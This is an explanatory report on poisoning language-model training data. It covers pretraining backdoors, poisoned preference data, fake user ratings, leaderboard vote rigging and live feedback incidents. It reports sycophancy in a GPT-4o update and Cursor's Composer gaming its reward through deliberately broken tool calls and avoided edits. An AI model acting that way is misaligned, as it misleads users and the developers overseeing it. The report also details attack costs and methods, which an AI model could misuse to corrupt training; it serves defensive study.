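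There are good reasons to doubt that the figure of 250 applies to commercial models. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Nobody has repeated the experiment on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The German backdoor also weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text, and how quickly it weakened depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples. The researchers did not give the models the later training that turns them into chatbots.

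A fixed number is not enough for someone who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on increasing shares of corrupted text and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Because the damage depends on the poisoned share, activists who hope to degrade models generally would have to produce more text as corpora grow.

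### What survives chat training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist through later training. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the text in most tests. They then trained the models on clean example answers, and after that with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

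They planted four behaviours, of which three survived:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating private instructions from the prompt | Yes | Survived, and was stronger in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Survived |

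Safety training did not fully restore normal behaviour on harmful requests. The trigger still often made the models respond with incoherent text, but not with useful instructions. Zhang and colleagues think their models may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour, and that a more capable model might learn it.

Gibberish also survived when only 0.001 per cent of the text (1 million tokens) was poisoned, but there was no clear effect at 0.0001 per cent (100,000 tokens). In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 420,000 poisoned tokens were enough, but 100 documents containing about 170,000 tokens were not. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different documents, but the results are consistent with a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens for this simple behaviour.

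Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1 per cent of a corpus. Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of the corpus for an early version of Olmo, and combining that with the 6.5 per cent of articles that Carlini and colleagues considered vulnerable gives about 0.27 per cent. Wikipedia's share is much smaller in the corpus for Olmo 3, at only 0.067 per cent of documents, according to Graf and colleagues. Even someone who controlled every Wikipedia article would fall short of 0.1 per cent of that corpus, at least when counting documents rather than tokens. Poisoning 250 documents through Wikipedia would still be easy by comparison.

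### A harmful action takes more text

Many models now work as agents that run commands on a user's computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run an attacker's command, which would be much more useful to an intelligence service than gibberish. The researchers trained three models on about 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, through training on example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning.

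The trigger was either a rare string of symbols or ordinary text that might appear in a user's request. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the harmful command.

| Model size | Success with ordinary text as trigger | Success with a rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
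| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

On a single attempt, the largest model produced the command about half the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8 per cent of the time with the rare one. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced it, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

The 0.1 per cent share was roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues planted only 250, the attack failed in all five tests. Their documents were short, about 200 tokens each, so their test with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison with Souly and colleagues. In that test, the largest model produced the command at least once in 1.4 per cent of tasks. With 50,000 documents, the figure was 0.8 per cent. Each of these results comes from a single training run and may be mostly noise, but an amount of text that reliably produces gibberish had almost no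 effect here.

Larger models may be easier to attack in this way. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size when the poisoned share of the training data was held fixed. They expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to test this. It is also unclear whether a planted command would still work after the extra round of training on high-quality text that many developers add at the end of pretraining.

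Poisoned documents written as ordinary prose worked better than documents that imitated chatbot conversations, so a filter that looks for chat formatting would miss the more dangerous kind. Searching for the planted behaviour may also fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models with up to 1.4 billion parameters a secret response that appeared nowhere in the training data, by poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens. They intended the secret response to let dataset owners check whether someone had trained on their data without permission. The method requires knowing the model's design and how it divides text into tokens, which attackers can look up for open models but often not for commercial ones.

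### From a comment form to a corpus

All these experimenters put the poison directly into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would get there if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of passing each stage:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

They searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment section and found one on 3.4 per cent of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with their own. These were short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. Extraction kept 71.9 per cent of them. The pages then went through the Olmo 3 filters, where 28.8 per cent passed the general rules, 40.4 per cent of the remainder passed the language check and 47.1 per cent of those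 passed the quality check:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker whose attempts each succeed with probability *p* needs about *n*/*p* attempts to get *n* poisoned documents into the corpus. For 250 documents, that is 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts.

The number depends heavily on the assumptions. It applies to pages chosen at random. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need about 6,300 comments, since 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) is about 6,300. But only 23 per cent of the pages with comments let people post without an account, so an attacker who chose pages at random and opened no accounts would need about 820,000 attempts. Moderators and spam filters would remove some comments, and a crawler would have to revisit each page while the comment was still there. Graf and colleagues measured neither effect, because they tested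 posting only on private copies of common website software.

A more basic problem is that a comment is much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used. At roughly 50 tokens each, 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3 per cent of the text that produced the backdoor in their experiment. Nobody has shown that so little text would produce a backdoor. The 0.13 per cent figure also comes from fluent questions and answers, and a comment full of random symbols would probably fail the filters more often. The figure of 190,000 is therefore an estimate of the attempts needed to get text from 250 comments into a corpus, not of the attempts needed to create a backdoor.

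Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but the revised comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. The filters score whole pages, so a comment's survival probably depends mainly on the page around it. Scoring whole pages also does little to separate a good article from a planted comment underneath it.

Graf and colleagues found no evidence that advertising slots could be used to poison pretraining data. They examined more than a million slots on saved pages and found no text advertisements. When they reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but largely with separate frames whose contents a crawler does not save with the page. None of the text they could read came from an advertiser. They did not test sponsored articles, which publishers place on their pages themselves.

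Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues inserted different kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia:

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |
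| Trigger attached to a harmful question and answer | 6.7% (the harmful content alone: 70.0%) |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the artificial backdoor triggers, but it would protect much less against propaganda, because a faithful paraphrase of a biased claim is still biased. A trigger made of ordinary words might also survive rewriting better than the strings in this test.

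### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues next tested whether comments of this kind bias a model towards one company over another. They wrote questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, and trained a separate set of models for each pair. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. After pretraining, the researchers trained them on clean example answers, a step known as instruction tuning.

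For each pair, they kept back 20 questions and answers that the models had not seen. They compared the probability a model gave to the biased answer with the probability it gave to the same answer with the company names swapped. A neutral model would favour the planted company about half the time. The table shows how much the poison raised that share when it made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens:

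| Model size | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million parameters | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million parameters | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million parameters | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Before instruction tuning, the shift was close to 20 points at every model size. After tuning, about 40 per cent of the shift remained in the smallest model and about 14 per cent in the largest. With so few test questions, the remaining shifts of 1 to 3 points could easily be due to chance.

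These comments were laid out like chatbot conversations, which a filter could recognise. Comments without any labels, the hardest format to filter, had nearly the same effect at first. After instruction tuning, their effect faded more than that of any other format in the larger models, and none remained in the largest, where the shift was −0.3 points.

Cutting the poisoned data a hundredfold, to 0.001 per cent of tokens, reduced the effect by a smaller factor. The largest model's preference still shifted by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after it.

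### Do the findings conflict?

The main results look like this side by side:

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Largest model | Poisoned share | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion | 0.00016% | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 7 billion | 0.001% | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | 7 billion | 0.1% | No measurable loss of safety |
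| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a trigger | 4 billion | 0.1% | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preference without a trigger | 7 billion | 0.1% | Survived |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference without a trigger | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | Mostly faded |

The results of Souly and colleagues are compatible with those of Graf and colleagues. Souly and colleagues stopped before instruction tuning, and the preferences planted by Graf and colleagues were also strong at that stage. A small number of documents may be enough to plant preferences as well as backdoors. In the preference experiment, about 260,000 planted tokens shifted the smallest model by 9.5 points, and about 280,000 shifted the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, although the larger model was trained on eleven times as much text. Other pairs of results match less well, and Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment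 to test this, but the comparison suggests that the effect on preferences depends on the amount of planted text as well as its share of the training data.

The difference appears during later training, probably because of what that training contains. Instruction tuning gives a model thousands of ordinary questions with sensible answers, which may weaken a crude brand preference. None of these examples contains the attacker's trigger, so little in them would weaken a backdoor. Safety training does pair harmful requests with refusals, which could explain why the backdoor that made models comply with such requests was the only one that did not survive. No one has tested this explanation directly.

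Studies disagree about whether planted preferences last. Zhang and colleagues found that they survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while Graf and colleagues saw them fade in much smaller models. Both groups poisoned the same share of the data and compared the probabilities of rival answers, but they used different questions, pretraining text and later training, any of which could explain the different results. Timing may also matter. In the further-pretraining test by Waight and colleagues, the government's articles came last, and the tilt remained after the model was trained to answer questions.

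Comments look like a poor tool for a state that wants to bias a model's answers. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, even a 0.001 per cent share would be 100 million tokens, or about two million surviving comments. At the HALFLIFE rate, that would take around 1.5 billion attempts on random pages. A government's own media can supply that much text far more easily. State-controlled outlets already account for about 0.18 per cent of English pages in FineWeb, which is more than the highest share in these experiments, although the share devoted to any one claim is far smaller.

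Planting a backdoor requires much less text, and the main uncertainty is whether a backdoor in a commercial model would be useful to a state. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones remain in the finished chatbot. Only the companies that train such models can run that test at full scale.

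## Experiments on poisoning preference data and user feedback

Besides planting text for pretraining, an attacker can try to corrupt the preference judgements that developers use in later training. How well this works depends on what the attacker controls. A company that sells preference data, or a rater who both writes and judges answers, can supply a false answer and label it as the better one. An ordinary chatbot user can only send prompts and rate the model's replies. Most experiments assume a corrupt supplier, but the cheapest option for a state is to create fake accounts, which give it only the powers of a user.

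### Suppliers who write both the answers and the labels

Early work on suppliers dealt mainly with backdoors. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned the preference data behind a reward model to plant a universal trigger. Adding it to a harmful request made the model comply. Best-of-Venom, by Tim Baumgärtner and colleagues, inserted new pairs of answers into a dataset. PoisonBench, by Tingchen Fu and colleagues, provided a common test of how vulnerable models are to such pairs. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US research programme on backdoors, reports that poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through direct preference optimisation (DPO), and that simple anomaly detection did not prevent it.

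Wrong labels do more harm when an attacker chooses them than when they are accidental. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested reward models trained on data with the labels swapped on randomly chosen pairs. In a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers halved when about 16 per cent of the pairs had wrong labels. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at about 33 per cent.

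In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a reward model's internal features to choose which preference labels to flip. They found 32 safety-related features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a neural network's activity into features people can interpret. They then flipped the labels on the pairs where the better answer was most clearly the safer one. Reward models trained on the altered data became much worse at judging safety, while their scores on ordinary chat hardly changed. A developer who tested only general quality would probably miss the damage.

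An attack can also leave every label correct. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes slight changes to the pictures in preference pairs for models that read images. A second rater checking the labels would agree with them.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, treated the supplier's task as a mathematical problem. The attacker looks for the smallest set of added pairs, *D*, that satisfies

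‖π† − L(D̄ ∪ D, μ)‖ ≤ ε

Here π† is the behaviour the attacker wants, D̄ is the existing honest data, μ is the model before this training, and *L* is the training method. The trained model must end up within a distance ε of the target. Nika and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on the size of *D*. For both DPO and reward-model training, these bounds depend on the amount of honest data and the target's distance from the starting model. The further away the target is, the more strongly DPO holds the model near its starting point, compared with reward-model training.

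*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites this analysis as evidence that an attacker may need to add a large poisoned set. That is a fair reading, but the attacker in the analysis wants to control the model's behaviour on every prompt. A government that wants to influence only the model's answers about one border dispute may need fewer poisoned pairs.

When a program can check answers, as in mathematics, developers can let it score them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this kind of training uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could poison, although an attack is still possible if untrusted computers generate the answers. No program can check who is to blame for a war, so scoring political answers will probably still depend on someone's judgement.

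### Preferences that models learn but rarely express

A supplier also has to persuade a developer to use the data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) designed poisoned datasets that plant a backdoor in a model and also raise its score on a public test, which gives developers a reason to adopt them. In all 30 combinations of task, model family and attack method, the score rose and the backdoor worked in at least 82 per cent of trials on new prompts. They put the poison in example answers, which a model learns to imitate directly.

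Poisoned preference pairs were much less effective. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues reported training two models with DPO on data in which 10 per cent of the pairs were poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the answer marked as better expressed a negative view of AI, and the other gave similar information without that view. The trigger was any question about AI, which makes the experiment closer to narrative tilt than one triggered by a nonsense word.

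| Measure | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs on which the model favoured the planted answer, before training | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after training | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New questions about AI that drew a negative answer, before training | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after training | 30% | 7% |

Both models had learned the planted preference almost perfectly, yet they seldom acted on it when they wrote answers of their own. Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the quantity DPO works on. For each pair, they measured

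m = ln p(better answer) − ln p(worse answer)

where *p* is the probability that the model writes that answer. DPO increases this difference, and it can do so by making the worse answer less likely. Suppose a model has a 1 in a million chance of writing the planted answer and a 2 in a million chance of writing the neutral one. If training cuts the neutral answer to 1 in 10 million and leaves the planted one alone, the model now favours the planted answer but is no more likely to write it.

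Measuring how well a model has learned the poisoned pairs would therefore greatly overstate the damage. A helpfulness test alone would not reveal the poisoning, because both models scored higher on one after the poisoned training. The comparison with example answers also suggests that a corrupt writer of examples is more dangerous than a corrupt judge, though the two sets of experiments used different models and tasks.

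### Users who can only prompt and rate

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) tested whether users who can rate a model's answers but not write them can change what the model states as fact, as well as its tone.

The attack relies on the randomness in a model's output. The user writes a prompt that the model sometimes answers with a true statement and sometimes with a false one. The user then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones, and repeats this many times. If the company trains on these ratings, the model may make the false statement when someone else asks an ordinary question on the subject.

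Hillel and colleagues mainly used a training method called KTO, which learns from single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each rated answer, training tries to reduce

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

The rating *f* is +1 or −1, β is a constant that sets how strongly ratings count, and σ is the same S-shaped function that turns reward scores into probabilities. The term *r* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is under the model being trained than under a reference copy, and *z* is a baseline for how far the model has moved from that copy overall. Reducing the loss makes an upvoted answer more likely and a downvoted one less likely.

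This formula does not distinguish style from content. If the upvoted answer says that an invented animal lives in Africa, training makes those words more likely. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the change can also affect its answer to a plain question about the animal.

The attack works best when the two replies are about equally likely. If the model gives the false reply with probability *p*, the user can reward it in a fraction *p* of attempts. Each reward has an effect roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, because a reply that is already almost certain cannot become much more likely. The average effect per attempt is therefore roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99.

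Models were easy to steer into this middle range. With prompts of this kind, GPT-5 produced the false statement 43 per cent of the time, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters 47 per cent, and Zephyr, another open model of that size, 68 per cent.

For the main experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 imitated the record an attacker would leave, and the other 1,800 came from a public preference dataset. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about invented animals and counted how often it chose the false claim over the correct statement that no such animal exists:

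| Training | False claim chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| User attack | 51% |
| User attack, with the target question added to each prompt | 65% |
| Direct access to the training data | 97% |

The last row shows what a supplier could do with the same number of examples. In this experiment, the attack was about a third less effective when the attacker could not control the text. The model's score on a short general knowledge test changed little, so routine quality checks would not have revealed the attack.

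The method also worked on false financial news, such as an invented stock market crash. The model went from choosing the false headline 34 per cent of the time to about 81 per cent. The starting rate was high because small models often guess on such questions.

The attack's success depended more on the number of poisoned ratings than on their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headlines 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. Similarly, planting a backdoor during pretraining took a fixed number of documents. In some of the fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples even strengthened the planted behaviour.

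### Where the user attack was weak

Hillel and colleagues also asked open questions, such as what the invented animal was, which are a harder test of the attack than a choice between two printed statements because the model has to produce the false claim itself. The model mostly answered from what it had learned before the poisoning. This held for both the invented animals and the financial news, in training sets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40 per cent poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16 per cent of answers, compared with 93 per cent when the attacker had direct access to the training data.

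Insecure code was the exception. The researchers rewarded programs that switch off the check that a website is genuine, which exposes users to eavesdropping. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model included the flaw in 60 per cent of its programs in response to open requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the program both ways, so training only had to change which one it favoured, whereas an invented animal conflicts with what it learned earlier.

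If that explanation is right, political answers may be more like the code case than the animal case. A model's training data usually includes several accounts of a territorial dispute, and the model may give different ones on different occasions, so a group of users could reward the version they like without needing a special prompt to produce it. No one has tested this. The closest experiment, by Wu and colleagues, looked at attitudes to AI and gave the attacker a supplier's powers.

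The training method made a large difference too. Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment on invented animals with DPO and report figures of 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent for open ones. They call this comparable to the KTO result, which is hard to accept when the equivalent KTO figure was 65 per cent. Their conclusion that the weakness is not specific to one method is reasonable, but a developer would care about the difference in size. Wu and colleagues also found weak effects with DPO, so how a company trains on its ratings may matter as much as how many are false.

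All the training experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* used models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones. The researchers simulated the attacker's ratings and did not attack a real service. They also did not screen the feedback. Screening might catch this version of the attack, because many ratings repeat the same false claim in both the user's prompt and the answer. The most diluted test had 100 ordinary ratings for each poisoned one, but a consumer chatbot may collect millions of ratings. It is unknown whether the number of poisoned ratings still matters more than their share at 100,000 to one.

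### Rigging votes in model rankings

Public rankings of AI models are a feedback system that researchers can study with real votes. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site calculates the models' scores from these votes with the same formula that reward models use. It has released some of the votes as datasets. Leading developers use the rankings to evaluate and design models.

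To promote a model, an attacker first has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) did this with simple classifiers based on word counts, which were right more than 95 per cent of the time for most models. The paper then added fake votes to a private copy of the ranking built from 1.7 million past votes. Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes. Because the site picks models at random, an attacker would have to send about 206,000 prompts to get that many chances to vote for the model.

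Later simulated attacks wasted fewer votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) exploited the fact that the site calculates all scores together. A vote between two other models can lower a rival's score, so the attacker can benefit from every pair. The promoted model rose about five places even when it never appeared in a vote. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a language model to recognise answers and also voted against the top three models.

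| Strategy | Change in rank | Votes cast | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only for the promoted model | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Vote only for the promoted model | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| Vote on every pair (Min and colleagues) | up about 10 places | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Also vote against the top three (Cho and Kim) | 5th to 1st | 3,066 | 22,200 |
| Also vote against the top three (Cho and Kim) | 45th to 1st | 8,871 | 64,700 |

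The rows come from rankings of different dates and sizes, and in the third row the attacker knew every model's name. Cho and Kim warn that their numbers show relative risk, not the cost of attacking the live site.

These numbers are also weak evidence of how many votes it would take to change a trained model. Models near the top of a ranking often have almost equal scores, so a small change in the votes can reorder them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing the right 0.003 per cent of votes can change which model is first on Chatbot Arena. That result did not involve an attacker. A smaller ranking that relies on expert judges and carefully written questions was more stable.

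Defences can make rigging more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* gives the attacker's cost as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of the classifier

where *N* is the number of actions and *m* is the number the site allows per account. Without any defences, only the classifier matters, and it cost about $440. Limits on each account help little if accounts are cheap. At 100 prompts per account and $0.10 per account, which is the average price of verifying a fake X account, 206,000 prompts would need 2,060 accounts and cost $206.

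Refusing to count votes on reused prompts is more effective, because the attacker must then train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. Moving from fifth place to first would cost about $6,900 if only the prompts that led to a vote had to be new, and about $453,000 if all of them did. The more accurate detector that Cho and Kim built does not need a separate classifier for each prompt, so an attacker using it may avoid this cost.

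Researchers also tried to detect dishonest voters by comparing each account's choices with those of normal users. The test caught attackers who voted at random when their target model was not in the comparison, but it failed when they voted in line with the public ranking. Publishing a slightly falsified ranking exposed these attackers but also misinformed everyone else. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who cast about 20 per cent of their votes normally reduced the detection rate to 20 per cent and lost less than 15 per cent of the gain in rank.

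Finally, Min and colleagues discarded individual votes that contradicted past results. If earlier votes gave one model more than a 70 per cent chance of beating another, they ignored any new vote for the weaker one. The attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much looser filter. The strict filter also discards honest votes for the weaker model, which makes it hard for a ranking to reflect a real change. A similar rule for ratings of political answers would remove sincere minority opinions along with the planted ones.

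When the first of these studies appeared in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, vote limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. It said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The researchers who worked with the site on these defences concede that the defences could hardly stop an attacker with enough money to hire many real people to vote.

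## What has gone wrong in live feedback systems and labelling work

Experiments with malicious ratings have used small models and simulated users. Incidents at AI companies and their suppliers show how real feedback systems fail, although much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from anonymous former workers. In the best-documented failure, user ratings helped change a leading chatbot's behaviour, and no attacker is known to have been involved.

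### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added the reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

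A made-up example shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give the frank answer 0.2 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings make up 10 per cent of the total score, the frank answer wins by 0.92 to 0.81. If they make up 30 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.83 to 0.76. OpenAI has not published the real weights, but if the main signal scored two accounts of a border dispute equally, ratings would decide between them even at 10 per cent.

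OpenAI's pre-release tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results mostly looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because a small group of users had tried it and liked it. The measures in that trial included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly checking the model with the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. Fake accounts in such a trial could distort the check as well as the training.

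By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even when trial results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

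OpenAI's account is first-hand, and in it the company admits a mistake it had reasons to play down. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for the same update without the ratings signal. It is therefore uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

The case is also an imperfect guide to an attack. Many honest users probably rewarded flattery, whereas a state would have to supply most of the ratings favouring its version of a border dispute. But a political slant would be harder to notice, because only people who asked about the border would see it, while anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could notice the flattery.

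### Cursor's five-hour loop

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas Cursor can retrain its programming model, Composer, on users' responses several times a day. Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 that each cycle uses billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and adjusts all the model's parameters. Cursor releases the result only if its tests show no significant decline.

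In a trial with users, this training increased the measure of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 per cent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent.

Cursor also caught Composer gaming its rewards in two ways. In one, the model exploited how Cursor handled its tools, which it uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task and thereby avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

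In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

### What fake users would have to get past

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to hide cheating, because people who need working code notice when the model fails to provide it. Each attempt to game the reward then becomes a kind of bug report. This argument assumes that users want working code. An organised group of fake users could reward a fault they wanted to plant, and the published description of the loop does not discuss that possibility.

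Such a group would need accounts that Cursor did not recognise as fake, and enough activity to affect training that uses billions of tokens. If one cycle used 2 billion tokens and a typical session took 50,000, only 400 fake sessions would supply 1 per cent of the data. Nobody has published a test of whether 1 per cent would be enough.

The group would also have to keep up the attack from one update to the next. Cursor trains mainly on responses to the version currently in use, so the fake users would have only a few hours to influence each update, and honest users might reverse the change in the next one.

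The new version would still have to pass Cursor's tests. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main test, CursorBench, uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. This makes it hard for outsiders to study the test in advance or tamper with it. CursorBench measures code quality and efficiency as well as whether the code works, so it should catch a general decline. But a model that recommended an unsafe software package only in one unusual situation could pass, unless one of the tasks involved that situation. The monitoring that exposed Composer's falling edit rate would probably miss such a narrow change too.

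Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, makes it possible to work out roughly how many fake users an attacker would need. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a system that handles over 400 million requests a day and needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next. They explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gains 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when a user rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

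0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. Suppose honest users see a bad suggestion 50 times and accept it five times, a rate of 10 per cent. If fake users then saw it 11 times and always accepted it, the rate would rise to 16 out of 61, or 26 per cent, and the model would learn to show it. Under this simple rule, the fake users mainly have to outweigh the honest users who see the same suggestion, rather than everyone behind the 400 million requests. An attack on a rare situation could therefore need very few accounts. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and a single update changes the model only slightly, so 11 acceptances would not be enough in practice.

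Few other companies have described loops this fast. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released new models every few months. GitHub's *The road to better completions* credits developers' feedback for improvements in the Copilot programming assistant and reports a 12 per cent higher acceptance rate. This suggests that feedback guides new versions, but not that GitHub retrains Copilot continuously.

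Some products learn from stored conversations instead. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a medication assistant with thousands of daily users. Its developers trained the model on conversation logs and compared it with the previous version in a four-week trial on live users. They also periodically pick out conversations the system handled badly. Fake patients could leave misleading conversations in such logs, but the developers would have more time to find them than the five hours Cursor has.

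### Spam and false identities among paid raters

Companies that hire people to write and judge answers do not always know who does the work. The most detailed allegations concern Scale AI, a data supplier in which Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in 2025. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an *Inc.* report on leaked documents about a project to train Google's AI systems.

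The project was supposed to use experts, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors filled it with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Former workers told *Inc.* that many spammers still got paid, and that some the company caught came back by using a VPN to hide their location. One recalled that managers had assigned 800 spammers to a single team. Supervisors were advised to check submissions with a tool for detecting AI-written text.

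Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said that it removed spam before sending work to customers. The leaked documents are good evidence that the company had a spam problem, but they do not show how much spam reached Google. These workers also wanted easy money, whereas a rater with a political aim would submit careful work, which is harder to recognise than gibberish.

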